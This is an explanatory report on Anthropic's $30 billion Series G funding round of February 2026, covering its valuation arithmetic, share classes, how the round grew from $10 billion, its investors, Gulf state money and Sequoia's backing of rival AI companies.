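# Anthropic's $30 billion Series G round at a $380 billion valuation (February 2026)

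## What did Anthropic sell in February 2026, and at what price?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models and sells access to them to businesses, programmers and the public. Seven people founded it in 2021, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

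Anthropic (2026) announced on February 12 that it had raised $30 billion in its Series G round, at a valuation of $380 billion. No exchange traded the company's shares until November 2026. Before then, it raised money by selling new shares privately, in rounds that investors label with successive letters. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and Coatue, a US investment firm, led the Series G. Five other firms co-led it, and many funds and banks also invested. Anthropic intended to spend the money on research, product development and computing infrastructure. Its law firm, Orrick, reported the sale complete five days later in *Anthropic Raises $30B Series G at $380B Post-Money Valuation* (2026).

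### How a private share sale works

A listed company can sell new shares at close to their market price, but a private company has to negotiate a price. It negotiates mostly with a lead investor, which examines the business, agrees the share price and terms, and usually commits one of the larger sums. The other investors then buy on much the same terms. Many of them will not have examined the business as closely, so they rely heavily on the lead's judgement. GIC already knew the company, and GIC (2026) presented the deal as building on its significant investment in Series F, the September 2025 round.

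The investors bought preferred stock, which carries contractual rights that common stock lacks, mainly the right to get money back first if the company is sold or closes down. Holders can also exchange their preferred shares for common shares. A US company sets out these rights for each series in its certificate of incorporation. *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, published by the American venture capital trade association NVCA, is a standard template. A headline valuation puts the same price on a Series G share and an employee's common share, although the Series G share has these additional rights.

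Anthropic also reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that takes in $1.17 billion in one month can report $14 billion without having earned that much in any year. The faster a company grows, the more its run rate exceeds its revenue for the past year. If sales grow smoothly tenfold over twelve months, the revenue from those months is only about 39% of the run rate at the end. Anthropic put its growth at more than tenfold a year, so the gap could be wide. The $380 billion valuation was about 27 times the run rate.

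### Pre-money and post-money valuation

In a funding round, a company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The pre-money valuation is the company's value at the agreed share price before the new investment, and the post-money valuation adds that investment. Anthropic announced a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Subtracting the $30 billion raised gives a pre-money valuation of $350 billion.

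The buyers' stake is the $30 billion they invested divided by the $380 billion post-money valuation, or about 7.9%. A common mistake is to divide by the $350 billion pre-money valuation, which gives 8.6% but leaves out the cash the buyers added to the company.

The same calculation works in shares. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a headline price of $259.14 for Series G. At that price, a company worth $350 billion has about 1,351 million shares, and $30 billion buys about 116 million more, which is again 7.9% of the total of 1,466 million. By convention, this total is fully diluted, meaning it counts the shares that would exist if employees' options, convertible notes and similar rights became shares, so many of the 1,466 million had not yet been issued in February 2026.

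### Why the share price rose less than the valuation

Forge's prices for the three rounds from March 2025 to February 2026, with the share counts they imply, are as follows.

| Round | Date | Headline share price | Post-money valuation | Implied fully diluted shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E | March 2025 | $56.09 | $61.5 billion | 1,096 million |
| Series F | September 2025 | $140.97 | $183 billion | 1,298 million |
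| Series G | February 2026 | $259.14 | $380 billion | 1,466 million |

These prices predate a 10-for-1 share split in September 2026. Adjusted for the split, $259.14 becomes $25.91. Anthropic (2026) confirmed a listing price of $83.00 that November.

Anthropic (2025) announced Series F, a sale of $13 billion of stock, on September 2, 2025. By Series G five months later, the valuation had risen to 2.1 times its September level, but the share price had risen to only 1.8 times because the number of shares grew by about 13%. Someone who bought in September still held the same number of shares in February, so the share price correctly measures their gain and the valuation exaggerates it.

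Most of the $197 billion increase in valuation since September came from a higher share price. At September's share count, the new price would have valued the company at $336 billion. The $30 billion raised in the Series G brings that to $366 billion. The remaining $14 billion or so corresponds to about 52 million other shares added between the two rounds. Stock for employees seems the most likely source, though this can't be confirmed from the prices alone.

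Amazon's accounts offer a check on this. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic since 2023, carried its nonvoting preferred stock in the company at $14.8 billion at the end of 2025. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) raised the value of that stock by about $12.3 billion to reflect observable changes in price. This 83% increase almost exactly matches the rise in the share price. If the stock had gained in line with Anthropic's valuation, the increase would have been close to $16 billion.

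### Four blocks of shares at three prices

Not every Series G share cost $259.14. Forge lists four sub-series, which together come to almost exactly $30 billion.

| Sub-series | Shares | Price | Amount | Value at $259.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-1 | 58.5 million | $259.14 | $15.16 billion | $15.16 billion |
| G-2 | 54.3 million | $259.14 | $14.06 billion | $14.06 billion |
| G-4 | 2.1 million | $233.22 | $0.50 billion | $0.56 billion |
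| G-3 | 13.3 million | $20.93 | $0.28 billion | $3.44 billion |
| Total | 128.2 million | | $30.0 billion | $33.2 billion |

G-1 and G-2 account for 97% of the money and have the same price, dividend and repayment terms. A difference in voting rights might explain why Anthropic split them, since some of its corporate backers hold nonvoting stock, but Forge does not list voting terms.

The two lower prices most likely come from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms, often at a fixed price or at a set discount to whatever the next investors pay. A company with investors willing to pay $259.14 a share would not sell stock for new cash at $20.93, a 92% discount. The buyer must have held a right to buy at that price from an earlier time, when it was reasonable.

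Forge's figures show both patterns. The $20.93 price appears in Series E, F and G, and in Series H in May 2026, when new investors paid $589.01. Because it stayed the same while the market price rose more than tenfold, it looks like a term in an old contract. The $233.22 price is 10% below $259.14, and the same discount appears in Series D ($27.00 against $30.00) and Series E ($50.48 against $56.09).

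The discounted Series E shares almost certainly came from convertible notes. Forge names Amazon as the sole investor in the block at $50.48, and Amazon reported that all $8.0 billion it had invested by the end of 2025 went into convertible notes. Amazon also converted some of its remaining notes into preferred stock in the first quarter of 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years*, Anthropic's latest funding round triggered that conversion.

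Amazon's converted notes do not quite match the $20.93 block. Amazon booked a gain of about $4.5 billion on the conversion. All 13.3 million G-3 shares would have produced a gain of only about $3.2 billion, based on the gap between $20.93 and $259.14, and the G-4 shares would have added very little. Amazon probably received other shares as well, and some of the G-3 stock may belong to other lenders. Anthropic had other large instruments outstanding in the first half of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic attributed $72.4 billion of its net loss for that period to changes in the fair value of convertible notes, derivative liabilities and simple agreements for future equity (advance payments for shares in a later round). This does not establish which of those instruments became Series G shares.

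The conversion of old notes is therefore still an inference, though a fairly strong one. If it is right, part of the $30 billion was money that Anthropic had received, and perhaps spent, before February 2026. Stock sold at the two lower prices accounts for about $0.8 billion, or 2.6% of the round. The converted amount could be larger, because notes can also convert at the full price. In Series E, for example, Forge lists Amazon as the sole investor in a $710 million block at the undiscounted $56.09. The announced Series F total also included lower-priced stock, since the $13 billion matches Forge's total only if one includes $420 million at $20.93.

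The discounted shares affected ownership more than the amount of cash raised. Holders of G-3 shares paid $278 million for stock worth $3.4 billion at the headline price. Series G totaled 128.2 million shares across all four blocks, or about 8.7% of the company, compared with the 7.9% that the headline figures imply.

Anthropic counted part of the investments that Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced toward the $30 billion. Sales of Series G stock also continued after the February announcement. EconoTimes reports, citing Amazon's accounts, that Amazon bought $5 billion of nonvoting Series G shares in the second quarter of 2026. This was probably on top of the $30 billion, because Amazon was not among the investors Anthropic named in February and bought the shares around the time it amended its cloud contract with the company.

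### The liquidation preference

Series G is preferred stock, so its holders are paid before common stockholders. According to Forge's data, it has a 1.0x non-participating liquidation preference and converts into common stock one for one. If Anthropic were acquired or wound up, each holder could either take back the original price of the share or convert to common stock and split the proceeds with everyone else. Because the preference is non-participating, a holder could not do both. The stock also carries a 6% non-cumulative dividend, which means that if the board does not declare a dividend one year, Anthropic does not owe it later.

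In a $250 billion sale of Anthropic shortly after the round, an equal split among 1,466 million shares would give about $170 a share, ignoring debts. Series G holders who had paid $259.14 a share would do better to claim their money back. They and the G-4 holders would take about $29.7 billion, leaving about $163 for each remaining share. The G-3 holders would convert and take the $163, since their preference entitles them to only $20.93 a share. In a $1 trillion sale, the preference would be worthless because a converted share would bring about $680.

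For an investor who paid the full price, the liquidation preference matters in any sale below about $380 billion. It would wipe out the common shareholders only if the company's value collapsed, because the preferences of Series C through G, which rank equally in Forge's data, total about $52 billion, roughly a seventh of the post-money valuation. These are ordinary terms. An investor who was seriously worried about losing money would have asked for a multiple above 1.0 or for participation.

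Still, the preference has some value, which is one reason $380 billion was not what all of Anthropic's shares would have sold for. The figure applies the price of the best-protected shares to every other share, including common stock with no protection and options whose holders must still pay to exercise them. It also rests on the sale of less than a tenth of the company. If all the owners had tried to sell in February 2026, they would surely have had to accept less, while a single buyer seeking control might have offered more. A post-money valuation is better read as a way of stating the share price than as an appraisal of the business.

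Companies also use the Series G price to value Anthropic shares they still hold. At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $74.2 billion, with $42.2 billion in notes and $32.0 billion in preferred stock. Fortune (2026) reported that this reflected the Series G valuation. The revaluation and the note conversion together added about $16.8 billion in paper gains to Amazon's pre-tax income for the quarter. Amazon classifies these values as Level 3, the accounting category for estimates that depend on a company's own assumptions because there is no active market price. Its estimate for the notes also includes a discount because they are hard to sell.

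### How large the round was

At $30 billion, Series G was more than twice the size of Series F. It was the second-largest private funding round in history at the time, according to The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation*. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had raised the largest, $40 billion, in March 2025.

Within four months of its announcement, Series G had dropped to, at best, the fourth-largest private round. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic closed a $65 billion Series H in May at $965 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

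## How did a $10 billion round become a $30 billion one?

The first reports of the round appeared on January 7, 2026, and put it at $10 billion. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly seeking to raise $10B at $350B valuation* (2026), sources told the Wall Street Journal that Coatue and GIC would lead it at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) gave the same figures, though one person warned that the total might change. CNBC reported that Anthropic had signed a term sheet, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Signs Term Sheet for $10 Billion Raise*. A term sheet sets out the price and main terms but is mostly non-binding.

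On January 18 the Financial Times reported a larger target of at least $25 billion. Most of the difference came from the investment of up to $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced in November, which CNBC had treated as separate from the $10 billion. The Financial Times added the two together, according to PYMNTS's *Sequoia Wants In on Anthropic’s $25 Billion Funding Round*. The newspaper also reported that GIC and Coatue were putting in $1.5 billion each. Reuters said in *Sequoia to join GIC, Coatue in Anthropic investment, FT reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story.

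The first clear increase came on January 27, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic would raise about $20 billion, double its original target. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026) said Anthropic would lock in $10 billion to $15 billion as early as that day and raise the rest in the following weeks. CNBC reported the same day that the round had already closed at between $10 billion and $15 billion. Crypto Craft's *Anthropic closes latest funding round above $10 billion and could go higher*, a repost of the CNBC story, attributes the figure to three unnamed people, who said it could still grow if Microsoft and Nvidia contributed. Both accounts could be right if CNBC was describing the first of several closings.

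In early February, reports still put the round near $20 billion. Mascarenhas and Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic plans employee tender offer at US$350 bil valuation*, wrote on February 4 that it could raise more than $20 billion. Fernholz (2026), in *Anthropic closes in on $20B round*, reported on February 9 that the round was in its final stages. On February 10, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was negotiating to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic announced the $30 billion round on February 12.

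| Date (2026) | Outlet | Amount | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 7 | Wall Street Journal | $10 billion | $350 billion pre-money | Talks |
| January 7 | Bloomberg | $10 billion | $350 billion pre-money | Talks |
| January 7 | CNBC | $10 billion | $350 billion pre-money | Term sheet signed |
| January 18 | Financial Times | At least $25 billion, with Microsoft and Nvidia | $350 billion | Target, with some commitments |
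| January 27 | Financial Times | About $20 billion | $350 billion | First $10–15 billion about to close |
| January 27 | CNBC | $10–15 billion | $350 billion | Closed, could still grow |
| February 4 | Mascarenhas and Ghaffary, Bloomberg | Could exceed $20 billion | $350 billion pre-money | Talks continuing |
| February 9 | Fernholz, TechCrunch | $20 billion | $350 billion | Final stages |
| February 10 | Bloomberg | More than $20 billion | Not given | MGX close to joining |
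| February 12 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion post-money | Closed |

Without Microsoft and Nvidia's money, the round grew to less than three times its original target. The $10 billion in the January 7 reports excluded their investment, while the final $30 billion included what Anthropic called "a portion" of it. If that portion was close to the full $15 billion, the other investors supplied about $15 billion, or one and a half times the target. If it was very small, they supplied nearly three times the target.

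### How a company enlarges a round

Once a lead investor has agreed a price, other investors request allocations, which are the amounts they would like to buy at that price. If the requests add up to more than the company planned to sell, it can cut them back, try to renegotiate a higher price, or issue more shares. To issue more, it needs its board's approval and enough authorised shares in its certificate of incorporation. It can also sell the shares in several closings, which lets it collect the first investors' money while it is still negotiating with later ones.

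Anthropic issued more shares and probably also gave many investors less than they requested. Fintool's *Anthropic Closes $10-15B Funding Round at $350B Valuation* (2026) cites an investor who told the Financial Times that interest was up to six times what Anthropic had sought. Particle.news' *Anthropic Closes $10–15 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* gives the range as five to six times. If Anthropic had sought $10 billion, that would mean requests for $50 billion to $60 billion.

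The evidence for $60 billion of firm demand is thin. The investor quoted was unnamed, and investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more than they want. Interest was certainly well above $10 billion, since Anthropic sold far more than that.

Series F had grown in much the same way. In mid-August 2025, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to raise $3 billion to $5 billion. Six days later, SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that strong demand had doubled the amount to $10 billion. The round closed in September at $13 billion, with the pre-money valuation still at $170 billion.

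In both Series F and Series G, the amount first reported would have bought a little under 3% of the company, and the final amount bought between 7% and 8%. Two rounds are weak evidence of a pattern, but an investor who had watched Series F had good reason to expect the $10 billion figure to rise. A small initial target also helps the seller, because it makes shares look scarce while the lead investor is still negotiating the price.

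### Did the price change as the round grew?

Anthropic's headline valuation of $380 billion was higher than $350 billion only because it included the $30 billion of new money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026), published in April, gives $350 billion as the pre-money valuation for the round.

Share prices support the same conclusion. *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT)*, a table of Forge's data from spring 2026, lists the main Series G shares at $259.14 in entries dated January 26 and February 12. Forge takes the details of preferred stock from certificates of incorporation and related filings. A company has to create a class of shares before it can sell them, so a filing on January 26 would fit well with a first closing on January 27. The table's figures for amounts raised are less useful than its prices because they differ from those Forge published later.

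With the pre-money valuation fixed, each additional dollar bought new shares at the same price and reduced the existing holders' percentage a little further.

| Amount raised | Post-money valuation | New shares at $259.14 | Buyers' stake | What a 1% holding becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $360 billion | 38.6 million | 2.8% | 0.97% |
| $20 billion | $370 billion | 77.2 million | 5.4% | 0.95% |
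| $30 billion | $380 billion | 115.8 million | 7.9% | 0.92% |

A 1% stake in Anthropic before the round was worth $3.5 billion at the agreed price of $259.14 a share. It was still worth that after the round, however much Anthropic raised, because it had become a smaller percentage of a company with more cash. Enlarging the round therefore cost existing holders money only if the shares were worth more than the agreed price.

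Raising the extra $20 billion in February turned out to be expensive, because Anthropic's share price more than doubled by May. In April, the company was resisting investment offers that valued it at around $800 billion or more, and in May it sold Series H shares at $589.01. The extra $20 billion took 77 million shares in February and would have taken 34 million in May, a difference of just under 3% of the company. But nobody could have counted on that price in January, and waiting was risky. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) described markets as shaky when the round closed and noted worries about runaway spending on AI.

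Anthropic could also have raised the price per share once it saw the demand. At a pre-money valuation of $500 billion, for instance, $30 billion would have bought 5.7% of the company instead of 7.9%. But it had already signed a term sheet with GIC and Coatue at $350 billion, and renegotiating would have put the first $10 billion at risk.

### Why did Anthropic take more money?

Most of the press coverage attributed the increase to investor demand, citing unnamed people. Anthropic declined to comment while the round was open. Semafor's *Investors upped their AI bets, despite fears of bubble* (2026) reported the increase alongside other signs of enthusiasm in the same week, including a 7% jump in the shares of ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment. Some of the demand was probably for AI investments in general.

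Demand explains why Anthropic could sell more shares, but not why it wanted to. Fernholz wrote that competition among the leading AI developers and the cost of compute had made Anthropic eager to raise money quickly, only five months after Series F. This explanation is plausible, but Fernholz did not attribute it to anyone at Anthropic.

The only explanations from named people come from the February 12 announcement. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said the fundraising reflected demand from customers. Philippe Laffont of Coatue, which invested in the round, pointed to the company's focus on coding agents and business customers. Choo Yong Cheen of GIC, another investor, called Anthropic the leader in enterprise AI. All three gave reasons to invest in Anthropic, but none said why the round had grown.

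Anthropic's account of its business in early 2026 also helps to explain the demand. The company launched more than thirty products and features in January, including Cowork, which applies the technology of its programming agent, Claude Code, to other office work. It released a new model, Opus 4.6, in early February. Claude Code's run-rate revenue more than doubled between the start of the year and the announcement of the round, to over $2.5 billion.

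The dates limit how much these launches can explain. Investors had agreed to the $350 billion price by January 7, before most of the launches. The target had reached $20 billion by January 27, so Opus 4.6 can have contributed only to the last stage of the increase.

Rising revenue at a fixed price is a more plausible explanation. Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, put Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the company reported $14 billion in mid-February. The pre-money valuation of $350 billion was 39 times the first figure and 25 times the second, so investors who came in late paid the January price for a larger business. If Anthropic showed them its current sales, as companies raising money usually do, this alone could have caused a rush of requests to invest.

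### OpenAI's fundraising

OpenAI was raising money in the same weeks. Reuters reported in January that SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, was in talks to invest as much as $30 billion more in the company at a valuation of about $830 billion. That possible investment alone was as large as all of Series G. OpenAI planned to raise $100 billion in total, according to the technology site TechBriefly. It ended up raising $122 billion in March, also exceeding its target.

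OpenAI's fundraising could have left investors with less money for Series G, although some firms backed both companies. It could also have given Anthropic a reason to accept more money while investors were offering it, since OpenAI would soon have far more to spend on chips and staff. The second effect fits the round's growth and Fernholz's point about competition, but no named executive or investor has connected the size of Series G to OpenAI's round.

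### The fall in software stocks

While private investors were asking for more Anthropic shares, the company's products were unsettling public markets. Anthropic had released eleven Cowork plugins that adapt Claude to particular jobs, such as sales, legal work and finance. A Reuters report carried by LexisNexis (2026) said the plugins had sparked a "brutal selloff" in software stocks worldwide. Shareholders were debating whether AI models would take business from companies that sell specialised software for such work.

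The Series G announcement had little visible effect on share prices. Ji (2026), in *Anthropic is now worth $380 billion and sharing new details*, reported that Microsoft recovered from its losses earlier that day to trade up 0.3%. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing capacity for AI, recovered to roughly flat. Ji wrote that the news "seemed to" help these stocks, but the movements were too small to support a stronger conclusion.

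The sell-off and the demand for Series G may have had a common cause. Investors who expected Claude to replace much business software had a reason to sell software stocks and invest in Anthropic. The sell-off may also have drawn more investors to the round. But nobody involved in the deal has said so publicly, and the target had already doubled by late January.

### The employee share sale

Anthropic also arranged for employees to sell shares separately from the round. Mascarenhas and Ghaffary reported on February 4 that it was planning a tender offer, in which investors offer to buy shares from existing holders at a set price. Employees of a private company have few other ways to turn their stock into cash, and AI companies use such sales to compete for staff. OpenAI held a $6.6 billion tender offer in October 2025.

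Anthropic launched the offer later in February. TechBriefly's *Anthropic initiates $6 billion share sale at $350 billion valuation* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report of February 23, put the likely size at $5 billion to $6 billion. Current and former employees could sell shares, and the final amount depended on how many chose to.

The money from the tender offer doesn't count toward the $30 billion, because investors paid it to employees for existing shares. Anthropic received none of it, and the sale did not dilute other holders. In Series G, Anthropic issued new shares and received the proceeds, except for the stock that probably came from old convertible notes.

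Employees were probably offered about the same $259 a share that the Series G investors paid, because Mascarenhas and Ghaffary specified that the offer's $350 billion valuation was pre-money. Anthropic's post-money valuation was $380 billion by then, so if the $350 billion had covered all the shares after the round, the price would have been about $239, an 8% discount. At $259 a share, $5 billion to $6 billion would buy 19 million to 23 million shares, or roughly 1.5% of the company.

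## Who invested, and why did backers of rival AI companies join them?

Anthropic named 39 investors in Series G. GIC and Coatue led the round, five firms co-led it, and Anthropic listed thirty more as significant investors. The other two were Microsoft and Nvidia, which also supply Anthropic with computing power and chips. The table below groups the 37 financial investors by type. An F marks those that Forge also lists among the main buyers in Series F, the September 2025 round.

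| Kind | Leads and co-leads | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign funds and MGX | GIC (lead, F), MGX (co-lead) | Qatar Investment Authority (F), Temasek |
| Hedge and growth funds | Coatue (lead, F), D. E. Shaw Ventures (co-lead), Dragoneer (co-lead), Iconiq (co-lead, F) | Addition, Alpha Wave Global, Altimeter (F), Appaloosa, D1 Capital Partners (F), Greenoaks, Insight Partners (F), Jane Street (F), NX1 Capital, Whale Rock Capital, XN (F) |
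| Venture firms | Founders Fund (co-lead) | Accel, AMP PBC, Bessemer, General Catalyst (F), Lightspeed (F), Menlo Ventures, Sequoia |
| Asset managers | None | Baillie Gifford, BlackRock (F), Fidelity (F), Morgan Stanley Investment Management, Sands Capital |
| Private equity firms | None | Blackstone (F), TowerBrook, TPG (F) |
| Banks | None | Goldman Sachs (F), JPMorgan Chase |

Some of these labels are loose. Jane Street is mainly a trading firm, and KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters overview, describes Iconiq as a venture capital firm. The F marks may miss some investors, because Forge names only key ones. At least one entry in its lists is doubtful. Forge puts Coatue in Anthropic's 2023 round, but Coatue's founder, Philippe Laffont, dated the firm's first investment to 2025.

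Sixteen of the twenty firms that Forge lists for Series F bought again in Series G. They included both leads, GIC and Coatue, so the investors that negotiated the price already owned shares that would gain value if it was high. This is only a mild reason to doubt the price, since they also had to pay it for their new shares. D. E. Shaw, Dragoneer and MGX accepted it too, and Forge does not list them in any round from 2023 to 2025.

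Founders Fund was the only conventional venture firm among the seven leads and co-leads. Venture firms initially dismissed Anthropic as a science project, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Anjney Midha, who did invest, said more than twenty turned the company down. The first money came from people connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to choose its causes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round in 2021.

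By the time venture firms wanted to invest, Anthropic needed more money than most of them could supply. In 2024 Menlo Ventures solved this by pooling money from many small investors in a $750 million investment vehicle. Series G was forty times that size, and sovereign funds and large asset managers were better able to fund it.

### How much each investor paid

Anthropic did not say how much each investor contributed, and most of the amounts are still not public. The reported figures come mainly from unnamed sources, and several are for planned investments or totals across multiple rounds.

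| Investor | Reported amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| GIC | About $1.5 billion | Expected contribution to Series G, January 2026 |
| Coatue | About $1.5 billion | Expected contribution to Series G, January 2026 |
| Altimeter | More than $200 million | Expected contribution to Series G, February 2026 |
| MGX | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Contribution to Series G under negotiation, February 2026 |
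| Blackstone | $1 billion | Total stake under discussion, February 2026 |
| GIC | More than $4.5 billion | All investments to October 2026 |
| Iconiq | More than $6 billion | All investments to October 2026 |

The Next Web's *Sequoia’s big bet on Anthropic* (2026) reported the January figures. The February figures come from Communications Today's *VCs break taboo by backing both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI battle*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story published the day before Anthropic's announcement. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) reported the October totals.

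If GIC and Coatue each paid $1.5 billion, the two lead investors supplied a tenth of the round. Even if Microsoft and Nvidia put in the full $15 billion they had announced, about $12 billion had to come from others. That averages about $340 million for each of the 35 remaining named firms.

GIC's total fits the January report. The Business Times puts GIC's stake at about 1% of the company, or about 16.4 million shares at the Series H valuation. GIC would have paid an average of roughly $275 a share. Purchases of $1 billion in Series F, $1.5 billion in Series G and $2 billion in Series H would give almost exactly those figures, though so would other combinations. Iconiq's stake was worth about $17 billion at the Series H price, which implies an average cost of about $208 a share. That is well below the Series G price of $259, so Iconiq probably bought much of its holding in Series F, which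 it led.

### GIC's and Coatue's reasons

Besides Anthropic's focus on coding agents and business customers, Laffont cited its ability to expand those products quickly in a highly competitive market.

GIC (2026) credited Anthropic's market position to its links with the major cloud providers, its development of high-impact uses and its focus on safety. Chris Emanuel, who heads GIC's technology investment group, cited the company's leadership and technical depth. GIC also noted that more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic by February 2026, up from a dozen two years earlier. GIC counted safety as a commercial strength, alongside performance and scale, while Coatue's statement did not mention safety.

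The fund also described its approach as "lifecycle" investing, which means buying into a company over several rounds and keeping the shares after a listing. Chong (2026), in *'IPO and beyond'*, reported in November that GIC had taken part in three funding rounds in less than a year and would remain invested. A sovereign fund can worry less about overpaying in one round because, unlike most venture funds, it doesn't have to return money to its own investors within about ten years.

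None of this explains why $350 billion was the right pre-money valuation. Both investors were writing for publication alongside the deal, and GIC's statement repeats Anthropic's figures and quotes its chief financial officer. GIC's later investment is better evidence that it believed what it said. Its third round was presumably Series H in May, when the share price was more than twice as high.

### Money from the Gulf

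The Qatar Investment Authority manages Qatar's sovereign wealth, and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, co-founded MGX. Accepting their investment was a change of policy for Anthropic, which had refused Saudi money in 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly so that authoritarian states could not overpower them.

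Amodei announced the change to staff in a July 2025 Slack message that WIRED obtained. According to The Decoder, he wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". He called that a real downside, but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are", according to The American Bazaar.

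Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns* summarises his argument that the Middle East held more than $100 billion in capital, and that a company that refused the money would struggle to stay at the frontier of AI development.

Much of the criticism concerned who would profit. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the message with the principles Anthropic had written for Claude, which draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called it an ethical reversal. Amodei had already conceded most of this, arguing that refusing the money would be too damaging rather than that the money was clean.

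A more serious worry is that a government might use its stake in an AI developer to press for early access to models, data centres on its own territory, or silence about its conduct. Amodei's reply was that Anthropic would negotiate only narrow, purely financial deals with Gulf investors, which would give them no leverage over its technology.

That reply is stronger on contractual rights than on informal pressure. A company that expects to raise money again has a reason to keep its existing investors happy, whatever rights their contracts give them. Anthropic raised three rounds in the nine months from September 2025.

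The sums in Series G were probably too small to create much dependence of this kind. If MGX invested less than $1 billion, it supplied under 4% of the round and received less than 0.3% of the company. Qatar's contribution is unknown. Forge lists neither investor among the key buyers in Series H, when Anthropic raised another $65 billion, though they may have bought smaller amounts.

The same evidence weakens Amodei's argument that Anthropic needed the money. Other investors wanted far more shares than Anthropic first planned to sell, so the company could probably have filled Series G without Gulf investors. But Amodei could not have known this in July 2025. The first reports of Series F that summer put the round at only $3 billion to $5 billion.

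### Sequoia backs a third AI developer

Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's oldest and best-known venture firms, was among the investors Anthropic listed in February. The Financial Times had reported on January 18, 2026 that it planned to join the round. eWeek's *Sequoia Joins AI Investment in Anthropic* (2026) described this as Sequoia's first investment in the company. Sequoia already backed two of Anthropic's rivals. It had owned shares in OpenAI since 2021 and had bought more in several later rounds, and it also held a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

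Venture firms had traditionally avoided backing competitors because they bought large stakes in young companies, took board seats and helped run the businesses. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public, Benchmark owned 11% of Uber, and both firms had partners on those companies' boards. An investor in that position at two competitors would know the private plans of both and have to decide which to help.

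Sequoia had once followed this custom at its own expense. It led a $35 million funding round for Finix, a payments start-up, and then concluded that Finix competed with Stripe, a much larger payments company in which it already had a stake. In March 2020 Sequoia gave up its Finix shares, board seat and right to company information, and let Finix keep the $21 million Sequoia had invested.

Alfred Lin and Pat Grady replaced Roelof Botha at the head of Sequoia in November 2025, before the Anthropic deal. Grady had led the firm's investment in Finix, so he knew the old rule and its cost well. The change of policy began before they took over, at least in AI, where Sequoia already held stakes in rivals OpenAI and xAI.

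Sequoia declined to comment to Bloomberg on its AI investments, and the explanations in the press come from others. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Financial Times source who said Sequoia expected OpenAI and Anthropic to develop in different directions and serve different parts of the market. Smalera (2026), in *Sequoia is betting on three AI rivals at once*, inferred that Sequoia thought the AI market would be large enough for several winners. If the source is right, the companies will not compete much, but Smalera's explanation allows for fierce competition as long as more than one company prospers.

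The investment also raised a question about Sequoia's position at OpenAI. Gülen (2026) reports in *Sequoia Capital joins Anthropic’s $350 billion funding round* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said under oath in 2025 that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they made non-passive investments in competitors. According to Storyboard18, Altman said this in legal proceedings over Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and called the restriction standard industry practice.

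Altman's rule applies only to "non-passive" investments, which normally means those that give the investor some part in running the company, so an OpenAI investor can still buy Anthropic shares passively. Sequoia's Series G purchase looks passive because the firm was one of dozens of buyers and did not lead the round. The Business Times reported in October that Spark Capital was the only venture firm known to have a seat on Anthropic's board.

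Sequoia's role in Series H is harder to classify because KSL lists it among the round's lead investors, and leads usually learn more about the business than other buyers. The rule also can't undo what an investor learned before its access was cut off.

### Other investors with stakes in rivals

At least eight other financial investors in Series G have also acquired shares in OpenAI: Altimeter, Blackstone, Coatue, Fidelity, Founders Fund, Iconiq, JPMorgan Chase and MGX. Four of them are among the seven firms that led or co-led the round. Altimeter had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever.

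Some of these investors had closer ties to Anthropic's rivals than others. MGX had also invested in xAI and was a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Fidelity held stakes in both OpenAI and xAI, according to Analytics India Magazine. Iconiq got its OpenAI shares indirectly, when OpenAI bought Statsig, a company Iconiq had invested in.

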